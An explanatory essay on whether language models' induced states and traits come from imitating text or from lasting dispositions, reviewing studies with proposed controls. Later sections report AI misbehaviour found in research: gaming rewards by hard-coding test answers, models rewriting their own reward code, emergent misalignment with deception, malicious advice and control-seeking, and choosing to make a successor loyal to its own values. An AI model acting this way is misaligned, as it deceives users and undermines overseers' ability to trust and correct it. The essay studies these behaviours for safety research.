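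A disposition can also begin as imitation. For example, a model may learn a kind character from novels, and training may then fix that character in its parameters. Several of the training experiments produced dispositions this way.

### Three routes into a state

Schulz and Scheuber sort induced states by how they enter the machine, because the route determines which other explanations a researcher has to rule out. The first route, description, covers any input that names, describes or shows the state, such as a trauma story, an instruction to act like an anxious person, or training examples of anxious replies. The second, consequences, covers the outcomes of the machine's own actions, such as rewards or tool failures, when nothing in the input names the state. The third, perturbation, is a direct change to the parameters or internal activity, such as adding a steering vector.

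A study can mix these routes. In one that Schulz and Scheuber discuss, chatbots set their own bets on a losing slot machine. The losses were consequences of the bets, but half of the instructions also mentioned that the machine might have hidden patterns. The reasoning that the researchers scored as an illusion of control was most prominent with those instructions, which may have suggested it.

Olsson and Phelps's experiment shows why it matters how people learn to fear something. Volunteers who had only heard about the shock differed from the others only when they could not consciously see the face. *Social modulation of decision-making*, a review of research across species, concludes that the route by which social information travels affects how individuals perceive it.

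Watching someone else get the shock may be closer to hearing about it than this result suggests. *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure* tested 35 pairs of male friends. In each pair, one friend watched the other receive shocks after one signal but never after a second. Every observer reacted strongly to his friend's reaction. But when the observers later faced the signals themselves, only those who knew which signal had come before the shocks sweated more at it. This finding doesn't affect the contrast between receiving a shock and hearing about one.

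If pretraining teaches a model the way the volunteers learned by only hearing about the shock, then courteous conversation, the obvious measure of agreeableness, is the least likely to reveal a difference. Researchers would then need a measure that the descriptions in the training text don't cover.

Replacing questionnaires with behavioral tests does not separate imitation from disposition if the instructions describe the state being tested. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes a game that scientists at Google, Google DeepMind and the London School of Economics gave to nine language models. The models had to score as many points as possible, but the instructions warned that scoring high would cause pain, or offered pleasure for a low-scoring choice. Some models gave up points to avoid the pain, especially when the instructions described it as intense, and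 Gemini 1.5 Pro always did. The design comes from work on hermit crabs, which endure stronger electric shocks before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one. The models, however, only read the word "pain", and human writing is full of accounts of what people do to avoid it.

Perturbation avoids this problem when the text stays the same in every condition, but a model's reports about the state may still add little evidence. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected states such as pain into models' activity. In at least 98.7% of trials, the models' reports matched those they gave from the text alone, and usually they reported nothing.

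### GPT-4 after a trauma story

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item clinical anxiety questionnaire. The model rated statements such as "I am tense" from 1 to 4, giving a total between 20 and 80. The researchers ran the questionnaire alone, then with a first-person account of a traumatic event before each item, and then with both the account and a relaxation exercise before each item. They wrote five versions of the account, including a car accident and an ambush, and five of the exercise.

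GPT-4's average score was 30.8 with no story, which in people means little or no anxiety. It averaged 67.8 after the trauma accounts, far into the high-anxiety range, and 44.4 after the relaxation exercises, close to the top of the moderate range. Neutral texts, one about legislatures and one from a vacuum cleaner manual, had less effect than the trauma and relaxation texts.

Ben-Zion and colleagues call the anxiety metaphorical and write that language models cannot experience emotions as people do. They used the part of the questionnaire that measures passing anxiety rather than the part that measures it as a lasting trait. Their results could not have shown a trait anyway, because GPT-4's parameters never changed and the next conversation would start from the same state as the first.

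### Forecasting the result

Anyone who has read about trauma and relaxation could probably have guessed these scores without knowing anything about GPT-4. Schulz and Scheuber turn this thought into a measurement by asking other language models to predict the result. It works as follows:

1. The researchers decide which text the model will read, what they will measure, and how close a prediction must come to count as a match.
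2. They choose at least two forecasting models from other developers, if possible including one trained before the study appeared, and ask each whether it knows the study.
3. Each forecasting model sees the text and a statement of what the researchers will measure. It predicts the result for a healthy adult who has read the text and again for a language model that has read it, under several wordings.
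4. The researchers run the experiment many times to find out how much the results vary by chance, and compare them with the forecasts.

Schulz and Scheuber use a model from another developer as the forecaster, because it was trained on much the same public literature but shares little else with the tested model. If a copy of the tested model predicted correctly, that might mean only that the same parameters gave the same answer twice. Its failure would be just as hard to interpret, since models predict their own behavior poorly without training for it. The forecaster predicts what a healthy adult would do, which ties the forecast to what people have written about people.

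They applied this to the anxiety study with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All three models predicted the rise after the trauma accounts and the fall after the relaxation texts, and got the size of each roughly right. The models reproduced only these two main effects and not the scores for each combination of texts.

Two results did not match the forecasts. The published study found that the score fell after the vacuum cleaner manual, but this did not happen when Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment on newer models, so the fall was probably noise or peculiar to the original model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted, and this difference persisted across repeated runs.

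### What a match and a miss show

A match means that the experiment could not distinguish the two explanations. This is not evidence that GPT-4 lacked an anxiety-like state, because a model that had one would presumably give the same answers. In terms of the earlier calculation, the rise and fall were about as likely without the state as with it, so they should hardly change anyone's opinion.

A stable miss shows that something happened that the forecasting models did not predict from the literature. That is a reason to look for the cause inside the tested model, but it is not yet evidence of a state, since forecasts can also fail because of how developers trained the forecasters or how researchers worded the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5's large fall might mean only that the model takes relaxation texts unusually literally.

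The rule would also discard a textbook response every time, even if a real state in the model produced it. Schulz and Scheuber tolerate this because wrongly accepting a match would support a false claim about people, but they have not measured how often the rule errs. The problem is serious for a trait like agreeableness, because people have described agreeable behavior so thoroughly that almost any ordinary example of it would be predictable.

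The forecast also needs changes for traits. It works for states caused by text in the conversation, because the forecasters can read that text too. Post-training leaves agreeableness in the parameters, where no forecaster can read it. But forecasts can help researchers choose the situations in which to test a chatbot. Suppose the forecasters expect a chatbot to be as patient with a user who insults a third person as with one who insults the chatbot itself. If one chatbot is curt with the first user but patient with the second in run after run, researchers learn more about that chatbot than if it had been patient with both.

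Forecasters can make correct predictions for the wrong reason. They are also chatbots, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models from different families tend to give the same advice. A forecaster that expects patience may be right because its own developers also rewarded patience. The separate prediction of how a person would respond helps to expose such cases, because people often lose their temper when insulted.

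### The told copy

Schulz and Scheuber propose a different comparison, which they call a told copy, for a state that training has put into the parameters. Researchers take the model as it was before the training and put either the training examples or a description of the training in its context. The material stays there during testing, but the copy's parameters don't change.

If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading a description was enough to produce the change, and the researchers cannot tell the effect of training from the effect of the description. If it does not, training added something that the descriptions they tried did not supply. That second conclusion holds only if the copy can use such descriptions, so the researchers first have to check this on a separate task, since a small model might fail simply because it reads badly. Schulz and Scheuber regard a told copy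 without the change as weaker evidence than a wrong forecast, because reading something once need not have the same effect as training on it.

Developers have already run a crude version of this comparison for agreeableness. A base model with a few sample conversations in its prompt will play a polite assistant without any post-training. A told copy would therefore probably pass for agreeable in an ordinary exchange, and harder tests would be more informative, such as a long conversation with an abusive user in which the sample dialogues offer no guidance. If the trained assistant stayed patient there and the told copy did not, the difference would come from the training, or at least from more training than fits into one conversation.

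A told copy cannot rule out that the training strengthened a character the model had already learned from text, such as DAN. Researchers can check for this with the persona control, the copy they instruct to play the character. Schulz and Scheuber also suggest giving the same rewards to a machine that has never learned language, since it has no characters to strengthen.

Researchers making a psychiatric claim about a model must rule out the possibility that it is playing a character. Whether they must also do this for a trait depends on what they are claiming about it. If the instructed copy is just as patient as the trained assistant, the patience may well belong to an assistant character, and users can still rely on it as long as the model keeps playing that character. But the result would be evidence against the view that training built a new source of patience in the network.

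### What 43 studies had checked

Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 published studies of language models and other learning machines. Researchers induced a state by description alone in 22 studies, by consequences in six, by perturbation in five, and by a mixture of description and consequences in three. In the other seven, they measured models without inducing a state, as researchers do in most personality studies.

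Most studies had an identical copy for comparison, but usually recorded only a score or an output. No study of a machine trained on text ran a forecast or a told copy, and none ran a test that ruled out extrapolation from text. Nine studies did not need to rule it out, because the machines had never learned from text or every condition had the same input. Extrapolation remains untested in twenty-seven studies. In thirteen studies, the data supported some explanation other than a process shared with people. In twelve of those, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input reproduced the effect at least in part.

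Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, coded the 43 studies separately and classified 41 of them the same way. No person has checked the coding, and one of the studies is a preprint by Schulz. The label "untested" describes a study's design, not the model studied. Many of the safety studies in the sample, for instance, tested only whether a model would misbehave, and extrapolation from text does not excuse misbehavior.

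### Flawed code, bad advice

Safety research nonetheless provides some of the best evidence on how a tendency spreads. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed other harmful preferences in situations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on flawed code that the examples presented as teaching material.

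The change persists in new conversations and appears across very different situations, so it is a disposition in the broad sense. The patchwork explanation has trouble accounting for it, because nobody trained the models to give bad advice. The teaching-material control suggests that human text helped shape what spread. The code was similarly flawed, but a teacher who shows students a security hole differs from a programmer who slips one into a customer's software, and a model trained on text about both kinds of people could infer which one it should be. On this reading, the experiment supports both imitation and disposition, because the model takes on a character from text and that character becomes lasting in its parameters.

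Researchers disagree about this reading. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the narrow training wears away the earlier training that had made the model well behaved, so old misbehavior returns. The kind of narrow training must also matter, since training on secure code did not have the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect holds across model families and sizes but that its cause is unresolved, partly because researchers tested competing explanations on different data and models. It also cites work in which the misbehavior varied with the training set. Flawed code tended to produce attempts to gain control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice produced directly harmful recommendations. If training had only removed good behavior, we might expect the results to be more similar.

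Results are easier to predict when researchers train a model directly on the behavior they then measure. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on suspicious readings of ambiguous events, then tested them on ambiguous scenes, such as people talking quietly nearby. The Llama 3 version gave threatening interpretations an average probability of 89%, against 18% for the comparison model. The suspicion is in the parameters, so the training produced a lasting tendency, but the training examples had shown that tendency explicitly. The result supports the view that training made an imitation permanent, and gives no sign of anything more.

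### Reading bad answers instead of training on them

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues ran something close to a told copy for emergent misalignment. They showed models eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports in the conversation, without changing the models' parameters. Earlier researchers had used answers of this kind for fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and colleagues then asked 64 other questions and counted the coherent but harmful replies.

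The researchers presented the same harmful answers either as the assistant's replies to questions, with an open slot at the end for the next reply, or as documents to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview misbehaved less than 1% of the time after the documents and about 30 percentage points more often after the replies. The gap appeared in all ten sets of answers the researchers tried in each domain. It also held on the 35 questions furthest from money, physical risk and similar subjects, where the model misbehaved 28.6% of the time after investment answers presented as replies and 1.1% after the same answers presented as documents. People who judged a sample of the model's responses without knowing the condition found the same contrast.

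Asking the model to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate from 0% to 68%. A question-and-answer layout had no effect when the researchers labeled the answers as bad examples, so the format of the page was not responsible. The documents also had to be harmful, since continuing from harmless ones did not have the effect.

For this model, reading examples was enough to make bad behavior spread to unrelated questions. If someone had fine-tuned it on the same answers and found a similar spread, comparing it with a copy that had only read them would have shown that training may have added nothing but permanence. But the conclusion would have depended on how the researchers presented the examples. A copy that read them as documents would have behaved well, which might have led the researchers to conclude that training produced a new disposition. A careful test therefore has to include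 both ways of presenting the examples. Several other models Liu and colleagues tested showed no gap, so reading alone does not produce the effect in every model.

The experiment favors imitation, in the sense that the model continued a pattern already in its context. It also weakens the idea that only training can produce a broad, unified tendency, since a model can apparently form one within a single conversation.

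### Instructions that change what training teaches

The flawed-code result suggests that the meaning of an example matters as well as its content. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task it was for. Researchers trained a small model on programming solutions that cheated by hard-coding the test answers. For some copies of the model, they added an instruction that only passing the tests mattered. Under two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved problems better than it had before training, even though it had trained only on cheating solutions.

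A model that cheats without being told to has learned to cheat, but one that cheats only when told to has apparently learned something about following instructions. Similarly, if developers reward polite replies only in conversations that begin with an instruction to be polite, the model could learn to obey such instructions and be no more courteous without them. A researcher could test this by removing the instruction. If the model stayed polite, that would favor a disposition, but it would leave open whether the tendency came from a character in human text.

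### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Changing a model's training text is a cleaner way to test what that text contributes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. For one version, they filtered out stories about evil machines and most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining text in total. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well in them for the other.

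They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. The researchers had based the added documents on the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and held out the 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
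|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training documents about AI systems changed the choices the models made when acting as one. The good examples also improved choices on questions that no documents covered, so the models had not merely memorized the answers. The bad examples did not carry over to such questions.

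Tice and colleagues next put all the models through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AI systems chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples, which had behaved worse than the ordinary one before post-training, now behaved better. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target, but they leave the reversal partly unexplained.

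The tendency began as imitation, since it followed what the text said about characters of the same kind. It is also a disposition in the parameters, since it survived a later stage of training. The questions were simple choices between two options, the models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the exact figures may not carry over to the chatbots people use.

The four models' Big Five scores differed little on Lee and colleagues' questions about concrete situations, although the good examples lowered scores on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A chatbot's agreeableness score therefore probably comes more from writing about people, or from post-training, than from stories about kind machines. A direct test would add documents describing AI assistants as brusque to the training data, then compare the assistants' manners after identical post-training.

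Reading good documents also gives a model only limited protection against misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that it did not prevent emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned the models on narrow bad examples, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure for broad misbehavior that follows reward hacking. A model that acquires a tendency from descriptions can thus still learn the opposite from examples or rewards, so the route by which it learns matters here too.

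### Traits from reward alone

The strongest evidence against pure imitation would be a lasting tendency that arose from rewards and that no human text describes. Schulz and Scheuber found only two studies in which researchers induced a state in a language model using consequences alone.

In the first, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that let the models earn the reward without doing the work. The models later, rarely but measurably, rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their own reward. This disposition went beyond the tasks the researchers had rewarded. But human writing contains plenty of cheats and machines that seize control of their own rewards, so the training may have strengthened a character the models had learned from text. Without a told copy or a persona control, the result fits both explanations.

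The second is Schulz's own preprint, which follows the logic of the helplessness experiments. He made sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. The copies with control later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. If each copy were equally likely to win, this would happen by luck about once in 65,000 attempts. The input did not describe helplessness, and the difference was in the parameters. However, the copies differed in an ability, the speed of learning, and not in how they behaved toward anyone. He ran no told copy either, and the large literature on helplessness might lead a reader to expect this difference.

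Agents that learn by trial and error, without any text, offer a clearer case. Nikishin and colleagues found that agents that relied too heavily on their earliest experiences later learned the rest of their task worse than agents trained normally. These agents had no human model to copy, so the result shows that an individual history of rewards can have a lasting effect on a machine without imitation. The effect is again an impaired ability, though, and calling it a personality trait would be a stretch.

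A comparable test for agreeableness would start with copies of one base model. One copy would play long series of games that rewarded it only when its partner also did well, and the text would not mention kindness or cooperation. Researchers would then look for considerate behavior in a new conversation of a very different kind, chosen because forecasters did not expect a change there. Four comparisons would help them interpret any increase in considerate behavior.

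| Comparison | What it goes through | What it would mean if it also became more considerate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with unrelated rewards | The same games and number of rewards, but the rewards don't depend on the partner | Practice or further training in general produced the change |
| Told copy | Reads records of the games and has no training | Reading about the history is enough |
| Persona copy | Follows an instruction to play a considerate partner | A character learned from text may carry the change |
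| Learner without language | Plays a version of the games that needs no words | Rewards can produce the change without any character from text |

A learner without language can't be courteous, so the researchers would have to measure consideration through its choices, such as whether it gives up some of its reward to help a new partner. This is closer than a questionnaire to the measures biologists use on animals.
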